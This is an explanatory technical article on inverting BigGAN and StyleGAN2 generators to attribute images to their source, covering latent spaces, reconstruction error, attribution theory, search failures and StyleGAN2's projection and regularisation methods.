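# Inverting BigGAN and StyleGAN2 to test whether an image was generated

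## What are BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and what does it mean to invert them?

BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are neural networks that turn short lists of random numbers into images. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), a kind of model that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). Researchers from DeepMind and Heriot-Watt University published BigGAN in September 2018, and an NVIDIA-led team published StyleGAN2 in December 2019. Other models, mainly diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have since replaced GANs as the leading image generators.

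To invert a GAN, an analyst takes an image and the network and searches for the numbers from which the network would generate that image. If the search produces a nearly exact copy, that is evidence that the image came from the network.

### Training a GAN

During training a GAN has two parts. The generator, G, takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to be a real one from the training set. In its original form, training looks for an equilibrium of

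min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E is an average over many real images or many random vectors. Updates to D raise this quantity, by pushing the scores towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. Updates to G lower it, by changing the generated images until D gives them high scores. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each of whom improves because the other does.

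After training, researchers typically discard the discriminator (Lipton and Tripathi, 2017, *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*) and make new images by passing fresh random vectors through the generator, G. With its weights frozen, G is a fixed function. Its input vector is the latent code, the set of all latent codes of one kind is a latent space, and the set of all images that G can output from permitted inputs is its range. Each latent code gives exactly one image, but several codes may give the same image (Creswell and Bharath, 2016, *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*).

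### BigGAN's inputs

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan trained BigGAN on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show (*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, 2018). They built versions that generate images 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide.

BigGAN takes two inputs. The first is z, which has 120, 140 or 160 numbers depending on the image size, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second is a class label, such as a breed of dog, which the network converts into a learned class vector of 128 numbers.

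The network then cuts z into chunks of 20 numbers. One chunk, joined to the class vector, produces a coarse 4 × 4 grid of features. A series of blocks enlarges this grid into the final image, and each block receives the class vector and its own chunk of z. The block uses these to compute a number to multiply each feature channel by and a number to add to it. Both z and the class therefore affect the image at every scale, from layout to texture. A deeper variant, BigGAN-deep, uses a z of 128 numbers at every image size and feeds all of it to every block.

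An analyst who inverts BigGAN has to find both the random vector z and the class. A wrong class can spoil the result even if the search over z goes well.

### StyleGAN2's inputs and its latent spaces

StyleGAN2 takes over its basic layout from StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. The second version comes from Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, who redesigned the inner layers to get rid of blob-like flaws in the images. In its standard form it needs no class label, and an image comes about as follows:

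1. A latent code z of 512 random numbers enters a mapping network, a small network of eight layers, which outputs another vector of 512 numbers, w.
2. A second network, the synthesis network, starts from a fixed 4 × 4 grid of features that is the same for every image. The vector w steers each layer of this network by rescaling the layer's weights.
3. At most layers the network also adds a noise map, a grid of random values with no structure of its own.

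The layers control features at different scales. When Karras, Laine and Aila copied the steering signals of the coarsest layers from one generated face to another, they transferred pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Copying the signals of the finest layers mainly transferred the colour scheme and small texture. The noise maps affect only details such as the placement of single hairs, not identity or pose. An analyst who inverts an image and recovers w perfectly but not the noise will therefore get the right face with some of its hairs in the wrong places.

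StyleGAN2 is a design shared by several generators. Karras and colleagues trained one on 70,000 face photographs and others on cars, cats, churches and horses. Each has its own weights and can produce a different set of images, so a test of origin always checks whether an image came from one particular trained network.

A search through StyleGAN2's inputs can take place in several latent spaces:

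- Z is the space of the original random vectors z. BigGAN has only this space, alongside its classes.
- W is the space of the vectors w that come out of the mapping network. One w steers all layers.
- W+ is an extension in which every layer receives a separate w. For a generator with 18 layers, which is the number needed for images 1,024 pixels wide, a code in W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers instead of 512.

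The larger space, W+, allows closer reconstructions, so people who want to edit photographs usually prefer it. The extra freedom is a drawback when testing whether an image was generated, because a search in W+ can closely reproduce an image that the generator would never have made in normal use. Bermano, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-Art in the Architecture, Methods and Applications of StyleGAN*, note that StyleGAN was not trained on W+ and that codes there can lie far from those used in training. Karras and colleagues kept to W in the StyleGAN2 paper because codes in W correspond to images "that the generator could have produced".

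### Truncation

Both generators allow truncation, a way of sampling that gives up variety for better average quality. In BigGAN, the user sets a threshold and redraws every number in z whose magnitude exceeds it. Brock and colleagues show samples for thresholds from 2 down to 0.04. As the threshold falls, the images of a class become more alike.

In StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 the user pulls w towards the average of all w vectors, written w̄:

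w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ less than 1

When ψ = 0, every face becomes the same average face. Karras, Laine and Aila used ψ = 0.7 for their sample images and applied it only in the coarse layers.

Truncation also affects which latent space an analyst should search. A truncated BigGAN code is still in Z, but a truncated StyleGAN2 vector w′ may not be the mapping network's output for any z. A search in Z may therefore miss it, while a search in W can find it. If the user truncated only the coarse layers, the coarse and fine layers received different vectors, and only W+ contains that exact combination.

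### Inversion and reconstruction error

Inversion, which some papers call projection, is a minimisation problem. Given an image x and a distance d between images, the analyst looks for

ẑ = the z for which d(G(z), x) is smallest

For StyleGAN2, the search may be over w instead, and for BigGAN, it also involves the class. The image G(ẑ) is the reconstruction, and d(G(ẑ), x) is the reconstruction error.

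In theory, the error is zero for an image that G made, but in practice a small error usually remains. *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion* (Albright and McCloskey, 2019) lists the causes as rounding of pixel values when the image is saved, clipping of values outside the permitted range, and compression. Non-convexity is a more serious problem, because the error has many local minima over the latent space and a search can settle in one that is not the lowest. A large reconstruction error can therefore mean either that the image is outside the generator's range or that it is inside and the search failed to find it.

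There are two main ways to search for the latent code. The first, optimisation, starts a new search for each image. The analyst generates an image from a random or average code and measures its distance to x. The analyst then computes how a small change in each number of the code would alter that distance, and moves the code a small step in the direction that reduces it. The generator's weights stay fixed. According to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), the search usually takes thousands of these updates per image. Analysts often repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result.

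The alternative is to train an encoder, another network that predicts an image's latent code in a single pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but each inversion is then fast, although less accurate than optimisation. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that encoders generally cannot reproduce image content faithfully and sometimes fail to preserve the identity of a face. Hybrid methods start optimisation from the encoder's prediction, and *Image Inversion* (2025) describes the field as moving in that direction.

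For testing whether a GAN generated an image, optimisation (with or without an encoder's first guess) seems safer than using an encoder alone. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in the expanded version of *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, warn that an encoder may overfit to its training images, so that its reconstructions misrepresent what the GAN can do. They were concerned with diagnosing faulty GANs, but the warning also applies here, because a poor reconstruction from an encoder alone may be due to the encoder.

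The distance d can take several forms, and two recur throughout the literature. Mean squared error (MSE) compares the images pixel by pixel:

MSE = (1/MN) · ‖x − G(z)‖²

where N is the number of pixels and M the number of colour channels. It is simple and needs no further network, but it often disagrees with the eye. Blurring a picture, for example, changes its appearance a great deal and its MSE rather little.

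In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a measure that comes closer to human judgement. They collected 484,000 human judgements on distorted image patches and found that distances between the internal features of networks trained to classify photographs matched these judgements far better than older measures did. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting images from diffusion models, describes the calculation. Both images pass through the same classification network, and the program records the activations at certain layers (five for the commonly used network VGG16). It scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages it over all positions in the layer, and adds up the results across layers. Identical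 images have an LPIPS of zero, and larger values mean less similar images.

### Detection and attribution

Someone who asks whether an image is "fake" may mean any of these questions:

- Was this image generated at all, by any model?
- Did this particular generator make it?
- Which of these candidate generators made it?

Detection means deciding whether an image is real or generated by any model. Attribution means linking it to a particular generator, whether there is one candidate or several.

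Inversion tests whether a particular generator made an image. For StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues describe attribution as checking whether there is a latent code w from which the network resynthesises the image. Repeating the check for each candidate generator and comparing the errors shows which fits best. Although a successful match establishes that the image was generated, a failed match doesn't show that it is real. If a StyleGAN2 face network cannot reproduce a portrait, the portrait may be a photograph, or it may come from a model that nobody tested.

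How a test should work also depends on this difference. In a closed set, where the true source is known to be among the candidates, the analyst only needs to pick the generator with the smallest reconstruction error. In an open set, the image may be real or come from an unlisted generator, but one of the candidates will still have the smallest error. The analyst therefore needs an error threshold above which no candidate counts as a match.

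Inversion requires access to the generator. Albright and McCloskey assume a white-box setting, in which the analyst knows the architecture and weights of every candidate generator. Standard optimisation needs at least the gradients, which describe how the output changes with each input number. Xia and colleagues also list gradient-free optimisers, which in principle need only the generator's output for codes the analyst chooses, but online services that return finished pictures don't usually let users choose the codes. Analysts do have full access to BigGAN and StyleGAN2, because their developers published trained weights. Albright and McCloskey argue that such access is common, because training a high-resolution generator is so expensive that most users will download one instead.

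### Early work on GAN inversion

Bermano and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues (2016) with introducing inversion, as a step towards editing photographs. According to Xia and colleagues, Creswell and Bharath were the first to use the term "inversion". Their 2016 paper aimed at image retrieval and classification, for which a latent code might serve as a compact description of an image. In their experiments, a generator trained on handwritten characters also gave good reconstructions of characters from alphabets absent from its training data. For forensic use, this means that a close reconstruction does not by itself prove that the generator made the image, at least when the images are simple.

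Lipton and Tripathi asked whether the exact latent code could be recovered from a generated image. They took 1,000 images from a small GAN with codes of 100 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and ran 100,000 updates per image. Plain gradient descent recovered 98% of the codes at their strictest tolerance. They then tried moving any number that left the range back to the nearest edge, but this recovered only 98.4%, and in the remaining failures some numbers stayed stuck at the edge. So they instead gave any number that left the range a new random value inside it, and recovered all 1,000 codes.

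In 2019, Albright and McCloskey used inversion to identify which generator had made an image, and wrote that no earlier inversion work had addressed attribution. They inverted every candidate generator on the image and attributed it to the one with the lowest MSE. They tested this on faces with three other GANs (ProGAN, SAGAN and SNGAN), using a closed set that contained no photographs. In the StyleGAN2 paper, released that December, Karras and colleagues inverted both real photographs and generated images, so they could compare the two groups' reconstruction errors.

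## Why should a generator reproduce its own images better than others?

Reconstruction errors can reveal an image's origin only if a generator reproduces its own images more closely than it reproduces photographs or the output of other generators. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. If the generator made an image, some latent code gives exactly that image, so the error at that code is zero.
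2. Almost every other image is outside the generator's range, so every code leaves some error.
3. The search finds the best code, or one that is nearly as good.

Premise 1 is true by definition, at least until someone saves the image to a file. Creswell and Bharath used the reverse inference to diagnose GANs: if an image has no suitable code, the generator may be unable to model the image or some attribute of it. Premises 2 and 3 need more support, and both have exceptions.

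### How thin the range is

Premise 2 rests on an image having far more values than the latent code that produces it. Albright and McCloskey give the example of ProGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN, which turns a latent code of 512 numbers into an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,145,728 values. That is 6,144 image values for every number in the code. The ratio is the same for a StyleGAN2 generator of this size if the search takes place in Z or W, but falls to about 341 in W+. A 512-pixel BigGAN has 160 random numbers for 786,432 image values.

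A generator with one latent number could output only points along a curve, and one with two could output only points on a surface. A curve on a sheet of paper has no area, so a point chosen at random on the paper has zero probability of lying on the curve. Similarly, a 512-dimensional range has no volume in a space of 3,145,728 dimensions.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that if a network consists of weighted sums and standard activation functions, all its possible outputs lie in a countable collection of manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts) with no more dimensions than the latent space. Their proof uses the structure of the network because having few inputs doesn't by itself limit the dimension of the outputs. They give the example of Peano curves, which fill a whole square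 although a single number fixes the position along them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 don't quite fit the proof's description of a network, because they also multiply features by factors computed from the latent code. The conclusion should still hold for them, since these operations are smooth or piecewise smooth, and such functions cannot raise the number of dimensions.

However, a random point in this space looks like television static, and nobody needs a forensic test for static. The examined images are mostly photographs or look like them, so what matters is whether photographs fall inside the range. There are two ways to answer this, which start from opposite assumptions:

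- *Photographs can vary in every direction.* On this assumption, according to *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020), the set of all generator outputs has probability zero under the distribution of real images.
- *Photographs also lie on a thin manifold.* Arjovsky and Bottou consider this well supported. There are then two thin sheets in the same huge space, and they might coincide. But if both sheets move by independent random amounts, however small, then with probability 1 they either miss each other or cross in a set of lower dimension, as two walls meet along a line. A photograph has probability zero of lying exactly on the crossing.

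Under either assumption, a photograph is almost never exactly in the generator's range. Neither result gives its distance from that range, and Arjovsky and Bottou note that the two sheets may be arbitrarily close together.

### Why two generators have different ranges

Albright and McCloskey apply the result about random shifts to pairs of generators. The initial weights, the order of the training images and their grouping into batches are all random, so two separately trained generators are very unlikely to end up with the same range. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because training does not literally shift a finished range by a random amount. Albright and McCloskey expect the true generator to give the better reproduction "often (though not always)".

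GANs can also fail to learn whole parts of their training data, which is called mode dropping. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) studies object classes that generators omit. Two generators that omit different parts of the data differ in much more than fine detail.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Attribution of Deepfakes* that if several GANs modelled the distribution of real images perfectly, attribution among them would be impossible in theory. In practice, each generator has its own biases because training sets are noisy and incomplete, architectures are imperfect, and training can reach many different solutions. They expect attribution to become harder as generators improve.

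Albright and McCloskey tested how small a difference in training is enough for inversion to tell two generators apart. They trained pairs of small networks that turn 32 numbers into a handwritten digit of 784 pixels. In one experiment, both networks were trained on the same digits in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Inversion still attributed more than 70% of the images unambiguously in each of five repetitions. In another, one network was trained only on even digits and the other only on odd ones. The even-digit network approximated a 9 well despite never being trained on one, but attribution was nearly perfect because the network that generated an image usually reproduced it more closely.

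### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Where Did I Come From?* (2023), state the argument as a theorem, numbered 4.2 in their paper. Let M be the model and A(M, x) the reconstruction error that the search returns for an image x. The theorem has two conditions:

- The model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same image.
- The search is perfect, so it always finds the lowest error that any input can achieve.

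Then for every image x in the range and every image x′ outside it,

A(M, x′) > A(M, x)

*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the proof. If x is in the range, some input produces it exactly. The distance at that input is zero, and a perfect search finds that input, so A(M, x) = 0. If x′ is outside the range, no input produces it, so the distance is above zero for every input and A(M, x′) > 0.

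The theorem thus follows almost directly from the definition of the range. The proof also relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the distance is zero only for identical images. This is true of MSE, but LPIPS compares features and could in principle be zero for two different images. The second is that a lowest error exists. If a generator can approach an image without ever reaching it, that image is outside the range, but some codes still bring its error arbitrarily close to zero.

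Wang and colleagues conclude that a threshold can separate the two groups, but the theorem supports only a threshold of exactly zero. Changing one colour value in a generated image by a tiny amount almost certainly puts the image outside the generator's range, yet its error is at most as large as the change. The theorem guarantees a gap between the errors of an image inside the range and one outside it, but it sets no minimum size for that gap.

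The determinism condition matters for StyleGAN2, which adds random noise maps. Wang and colleagues suggest treating all such noise as part of the input, which satisfies the theorem but makes the input much larger. For a 1,024-pixel image, a single full-resolution noise map holds 1,048,576 values, 2,048 times as many as w. If the search can adjust the noise maps too, the range becomes far less thin and other images become easier to copy. Holding the noise fixed keeps the range thin, but an image StyleGAN2 made with different noise then no longer has an error of exactly zero.

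### A toy generator with two pixels

Suppose that a generator has one latent number and outputs an image of two pixels:

G(z) = (z, 2z)

Its range is the line on which the second pixel is twice the first. For an image (a, b), the squared error is (z − a)² + (2z − b)². It is smallest at z = (a + 2b)/5, where it equals (2a − b)²/5. Four images show what can happen:

| Image | Origin | Best z | Reconstruction | Squared error |
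|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | G, with z = 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 1) | elsewhere | 0.8 | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.8 |
| (1.02, 1.99) | elsewhere | 1 | (1, 2) | 0.0005 |
| (1.0, 1.9) | G, with z = 0.97, then rounded | 0.96 | (0.96, 1.92) | 0.0020 |

The images (1, 2) and (2, 1) behave as expected from the theorem. The image (1.02, 1.99) did not come from G but lies very close to the line. G generated (0.97, 1.94), but rounding to one decimal place changed it to (1.0, 1.9) and moved it off the line. The rounded image has four times the error of (1.02, 1.99), so any threshold that accepts it also accepts (1.02, 1.99).

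The theorem still holds, because rounding takes the image out of the generator's range. But saving an image rounds its pixel values, so analysts nearly always receive rounded images.

Chance matches should be less of a problem with real images than in this toy case. A two-pixel outsider has to satisfy only one relation, b = 2a, and can easily come close by chance. That is much less likely when an image has more than three million values and the generator has 512 adjustable numbers.

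Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) measured this gap in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, while studying how to reconstruct images from incomplete data. One of their generators was a small GAN that made 64-pixel faces from 100 latent numbers. Their search recovered images sampled from this GAN almost perfectly. For real photographs of faces, the average squared error was 0.020 per pixel, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. Rounding to 256 levels adds an error of about 0.000005, thousands of times less, so for that generator it could hardly have hidden the difference between an average photograph and a generated face. The gap may be smaller for a better generator.

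Even an untrained generator can come fairly close to reproducing a real image. Albright and McCloskey cite work by Kilcher and colleagues in which generators with random weights produced blurry versions of such images.

### When the search stops too early

Premise 3 is where practice departs furthest from the theorem. The error that an analyst observes has two parts:

observed error = distance from the range + shortfall of the search

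Bora and colleagues call these parts representation error and optimisation error. An image the generator made is at a distance close to zero from the generator's range, so any large error comes from the search. A photograph already has a positive error, which a poor search only increases. A test of a single generator therefore depends mainly on how well the search works on that generator's own images, because the test misses any of them on which the search fails.

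In the two-pixel example the search cannot fail. The error is a convex function of z, a single bowl, and every downhill path ends at the bottom. With a generator that is not linear, local minima can trap the search, and a single pixel is enough to show how:

G(z) = z³ − 3z

Suppose the image is 18, which the generator made from z = 3. A search that starts at z = 2 moves up to 3, where the error is zero. A search that starts at z = 0 moves down to z = −1, where the output is 2 and the squared error is 256. It stops at this local minimum because a small step in either direction increases the error. An analyst who looked only at this result would wrongly conclude that the generator had not made the image.

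*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* reports that searches over z are "quickly trapped in local minima" when they have to invert the whole network, so the study inverts only the later layers. Those layers can make every image that the full generator can, so if they cannot make an image, the full generator cannot either. But an image that they can make may still be outside the full generator's range. The same reasoning applies to searches in W+.

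No algorithm can invert every possible network quickly, unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, treat inversion as the yes-or-no question of whether an image is in the network's range. They show how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Each latent number stands for a variable that is true or false, and each unit in one layer outputs 0 if its clause of the puzzle is satisfied and 1 if not. The last layer adds up these outputs. The total can be 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test of whether 0 is in the range would also solve such puzzles quickly. Under a conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows roughly as 2ⁿ for n latent numbers. For n = 512, 2ⁿ has 155 digits. The worst-case time still grows exponentially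 if only a close match is required.

Those networks were constructed to be hard to invert, and trained generators may be much easier. Duman Keles and Hegde also cite proofs that gradient-based methods can efficiently invert certain shallow networks with random weights when the network can produce the image exactly. Lipton and Tripathi recovered all 1,000 codes from a small GAN, so near-perfect search is possible in practice for at least some trained generators. The mapping from W to images is smoother in StyleGAN2 than in StyleGAN, which should also make inversion easier.

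Wang and colleagues accept that a real search can get stuck, and replace the theorem with a weaker statement for practical use:

P(A(M, x′) > A(M, x)) ≥ λ

Here λ is a level of separability, for example 90%. At that level, in up to one in ten pairs of a genuine image and an outsider, the outsider could have the smaller error.

### Why restarts help

Restarting the search from other random codes gives it more chances to avoid a local minimum. In the one-pixel example, every start above z = 1 leads to the right answer and every start below it leads to the local minimum. If the starting points come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a single search succeeds with probability 0.16. If p is the chance of success in one search, then the chance that at least one of k searches succeeds is

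1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This gives about 82% for ten searches and 97% for twenty. Taking the lowest error is better than taking the average because a single success shows that a good code exists.

Albright and McCloskey ran the search from 10 starting points per image for SAGAN and SNGAN, and from 20 for ProGAN, which was harder to invert. In the failed ProGAN cases they show, the search had not converged and the best reconstruction was visibly poor, for example in the background or the face. Zhang and colleagues used three starting points per generator on 6,000 generated faces and attributed 143 to the wrong source. They inspected these errors and found that in most of them, all three searches of the correct generator had stuck in local minima.

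More restarts reduced the number of errors until it levelled off. Going by the formula, this is probably because the chance of success p differs between images, and for some it may be so small that a few more attempts make little difference.

### Different codes, similar images

A search can succeed without recovering the original code. In the one-pixel example, z = −1 and z = 2 both give the image 2. Bora and colleagues note that the range of a real generator can also cross itself. An image at such a crossing has more than one code. Even when two codes give different images, the difference may be too small to matter. *Towards Recovery of Conditional Vectors from Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that images can become visually indistinguishable long before their latent vectors become almost identical.

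In 18,000 reconstructions, Zhang and colleagues found that no search ended closer to the original code than it had started. The average distance from the original code rose from 1.99 to 13.00, although the images came close to their targets. They use the term "collision seeds" for such codes, which differ from the original but produce nearly the same image. They compared the faces at reduced resolution, using features from a vision network, so the pixels may not match exactly. In a separate test with handwritten digits, they compared pixels directly and started from the original code plus a little noise. They recovered none of the 1,000 codes, though the reconstruction error always fell to nearly zero when they used the generator that had made the image.

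A test of origin therefore relies on the error between the images, not the distance between codes. The recovered code can still be worth checking. Zhang and colleagues found that their searches tended to end at codes with larger values than the generator normally receives, and a match at such a code is weaker evidence, as it is in W+. Bora and colleagues add a penalty to the error, λ‖z‖², where λ is now the strength of the penalty, to steer the search toward codes of ordinary size.

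## How is an image projected into StyleGAN2, and what comes back?

Karras and colleagues published StyleGAN2 with a search method they call projection. It optimises the vector w and the noise maps together, with 1,000 updates per image. In the 1,024-pixel face generator, the 17 noise maps (one at 4 × 4 and two at every resolution from 8 × 8 to 1,024 × 1,024) contain 2,796,176 values, almost as many as the image itself. Adjusting so many values freely could make it easy to copy images the generator did not make, so the method limits how the noise maps may change.

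### The search, step by step

Before the search, the program runs 10,000 random codes z through the mapping network and averages the resulting vectors. This average, w̄, is the starting point for every image. The program also measures how widely the vectors spread around it:

σ_w = √(average of ‖w − w̄‖²)

This is roughly the distance from w̄ to a typical w. The program then fills every noise map with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, and repeats the following steps 1,000 times:

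1. Shift w by a random jitter (only in the first 750 repetitions) and generate an image from the shifted vector and the current noise maps.
2. Shrink this image and the examined image to 256 × 256 pixels and compute the LPIPS distance between them.
3. Add a penalty for any structure in the noise maps.
4. Compute how the total changes with each number in w and in the noise maps, and adjust all of them to reduce it.
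5. Rescale each noise map to mean 0 and variance 1.

Step 4 adjusts the numbers using Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each number's update according to the size of its recent gradients. The learning rate, which sets the overall size of the updates, rises from 0 to 0.1 over the first 50 updates and stays there until update 750. It then falls to 0 along a cosine curve, passing 0.05 at update 875.

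The jitter in step 1 is separate from the noise maps. It changes w as follows:

w̃ = w + 0.05 · σ_w · t² · ε

Here ε is a fresh vector of 512 random numbers with variance 1, and t falls from 1 to 0 over the first 750 updates. The paper's appendix writes the jitter as N(0, 0.05 σ_w t²), where the second entry could be a variance or a standard deviation. NVIDIA's released program, *projector.py* (2019), multiplies standard normal numbers by this entry, so it is a standard deviation.

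The factor of 0.05 applies to each of the 512 numbers in w separately. A vector of 512 standard normal numbers has a length of about √512, or 22.6, so the first jitter moves w by about 1.13 σ_w, slightly more than the distance from w̄ to a typical w. The jitter shrinks to about 0.28 σ_w by update 375 and about 0.05 σ_w by update 600.

Early in the search, the program therefore tests points scattered over a region about as wide as the whole cloud of ordinary codes. Each gradient comes from a different point, so small dips in the error tend to average out and w follows the broader slope. As the jitter shrinks, the search settles in one place. The jitter ends exactly when the learning rate starts to fall, which leaves 250 updates for fine adjustment. Karras and colleagues write that the jitter stabilises the search for the global optimum. It partly replaces the restarts in Albright and McCloskey's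 method, since the appendix describes only one starting point per image. An analyst can still rerun the whole search, with different jitter and initial noise maps each time.

Karras and colleagues shrink the images in step 2 for speed and stability. A comment in the code adds that VGG, the network used here to compute LPIPS, was designed for images 224 pixels wide. For a 1,024-pixel face, the program averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels into one, so differences that cancel out within a block don't affect the search. The two noise maps at 1,024 × 1,024 and the two at 512 × 512 hold 94% of all noise values, and much of the detail they add to the image cancels out in this way. A reconstruction can therefore match the examined image perfectly after shrinking and still differ from it in individual pixels at full size.

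### Keeping the picture out of the noise maps

During projection, the optimiser can adjust the noise maps as well as w. If a shadow in the examined image is hard to reproduce through w, the optimiser can darken that area by lowering the noise values there.

Karras and colleagues demonstrate this with one generated image and one real photograph. They project each twice, with and without the penalty from step 3, and show two of the resulting noise maps. The penalty keeps parts of the picture from ending up in the noise maps. Rescaling each map to mean 0 and variance 1, which the program always does, does not prevent this by itself.

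The leak would be a serious problem for a test of whether an image was generated. Real StyleGAN2 noise never contains the outline of a face, so a reconstruction that depends on a noise map that does is an image the generator would not make in normal use. The leak would also lower the error for photographs, which needs to stay high to distinguish them from generated images.

The penalty relies on a difference between noise and pictures. In a picture, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, while in random noise they are unrelated. For a noise map n with r × r values, the penalty is

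L = [(1/r²) Σ n(x, y) · n(x − 1, y)]² + [(1/r²) Σ n(x, y) · n(x, y − 1)]²

where the sums run over all positions and the map wraps around at its edges. The first bracket multiplies every value by its left-hand neighbour and averages the products. Because the map has mean 0 and variance 1, this average is the correlation between horizontal neighbours. The second bracket does the same for vertical neighbours. Both are close to 0 for random noise and close to 1 for a smooth picture.

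The quantity that the search minimises is

LPIPS distance + 10⁵ × (sum of all L)

The weight of 10⁵ makes the restriction strict. A correlation of 0.01 in one direction of one map adds 10⁵ × 0.01² = 10 to the total, while the LPIPS distances in the paper's histograms range from 0 to 0.5. A smooth picture with a correlation of 0.95 would add about 90,000.

A faint pattern under strong noise is harder to detect. If a broad, smooth pattern accounts for a thousandth of a map's variance, neighbouring values have a correlation of about 0.001, and the penalty is only 0.1. Karras and colleagues therefore also apply the penalty to smaller copies of each map. They average blocks of 2 × 2 values, multiply the result by 2, and repeat this until the map is 8 × 8. Averaging weakens random noise but preserves a smooth pattern, and the multiplication restores the noise to variance 1. Each halving of the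 map's width and height quadruples the pattern's variance relative to the noise, so its penalty grows sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 to about 26 and so on.

The released program averages the blocks but doesn't then multiply by 2, so its penalty for the same faint pattern is about 0.1 at every size. Anyone who repeats the experiment with NVIDIA's code therefore penalizes faint, broad patterns less than the paper describes. Both versions still penalize strong patterns heavily. It is unclear how much the difference changes the reconstruction errors.

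With the penalty, the search can still rearrange individual values in the noise maps, for example to put a strand of hair in the right place, as long as neighbouring values stay uncorrelated overall. This is close to what the noise does in normal generation.

### One vector for all layers

Karras and colleagues search W rather than W+, for the reason given earlier. NVIDIA's program enforces this restriction by adjusting one vector of 512 numbers and copying it to every layer before generating the image.

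Poirier Ginter (2023), in *Robust Unsupervised StyleGAN Image Restoration*, notes that the generator can rarely match a given target image in practice, so effective restoration methods extend the latent space to cover more images. The mismatch that these methods try to overcome is the signal an analyst looks for when testing an image's origin.

A search in W can return a code that the mapping network never outputs, because the program lets w be any list of 512 numbers and the network outputs only some of these lists. Although the search starts at the centre of the ordinary codes, the quantity it minimises includes no penalty for moving away from them. This freedom helps with truncated images, but it also means that a low error in W does not guarantee that some z leads to the image.

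Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, keep the search in well-behaved regions by penalizing unusual codes. They found that the ordinary codes follow a normal distribution after a simple nonlinear transformation, so its mean and covariance are enough to measure how unusual a code is. They also report that when people project images unlike the training data, the generator can reproduce pixels and textures, but a small change to the code distorts the image badly. This suggests checking a suspicious match further by changing the recovered code slightly and seeing whether the image becomes badly distorted. Their aim was better editing and generation, so a forensic version of this check would need its own tests.

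### Path length regularisation

StyleGAN2's results are due both to a good search procedure and to how Karras and colleagues trained the generator. They added a term to the training objective that makes the image change at an even rate as w changes. They did this mainly to improve image quality, and describe easier inversion as an additional benefit.

The term is

E[(‖J_wᵀ y‖ − a)²]

where the average runs over random vectors w and random images y. J_w is the Jacobian of the synthesis network at w. It is a table with one row for each value in the image and one column for each number in w, and each entry gives the rate at which that image value changes with that number. For the face generator, the table has about 1.6 billion entries.

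Training computes the vector J_wᵀ y, which has 512 numbers, without ever computing the full table. The vector equals the gradient with respect to w of g(w) · y, which is the sum of the values in the generated image g(w) weighted by those of y, so a single backward pass through the network gives it. The vector's length measures how strongly changes in w affect a random mixture of pixels. The target a is a running average of these lengths, so the term penalises any w at which the length is far above or below its usual value. To save time, training evaluates the term only once every eight generator updates.

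The term also evens out the directions at each w. A small step from w can move the image a long way in one direction and hardly at all in another. The singular values of J_w, s₁ to s₅₁₂, are the stretch factors in 512 perpendicular directions. Karras and colleagues show that the length of J_wᵀ y is distributed like

√(s₁²y₁² + s₂²y₂² + … + s₅₁₂²y₅₁₂²)

where the yᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. If all stretch factors equal s, this is s times the length of a random vector with 512 numbers. Such a vector nearly always has a length close to 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the result is almost constant and a single value of a can match it. If one factor is much larger than the rest, the result is roughly s₁|y₁|, which varies from nearly 0 to several times s₁. No single a can match that, and the penalty stays high. The penalty is thus lowest when all stretch factors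 are equal, at a/√512.

A generator with two latent numbers and two pixels shows why this helps a search:

G(w₁, w₂) = (w₁, 0.01 · w₂)

Suppose the stretch factors are 1 and 0.01, so the generator makes the image (1, 1) from the code (1, 100). We search for that code by plain gradient descent on the squared error, starting at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5. The first update sets w₁ to exactly 1. But w₂ has so little effect on the image that each update moves it only a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to 100. After 1,000 updates the reconstruction is about (1, 0.095), and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the image is outside the generator's range. A larger step size would speed up w₂, but w₁ doesn't converge if the step size is 1 or more. If both stretch factors were 1, a single update would find the code.

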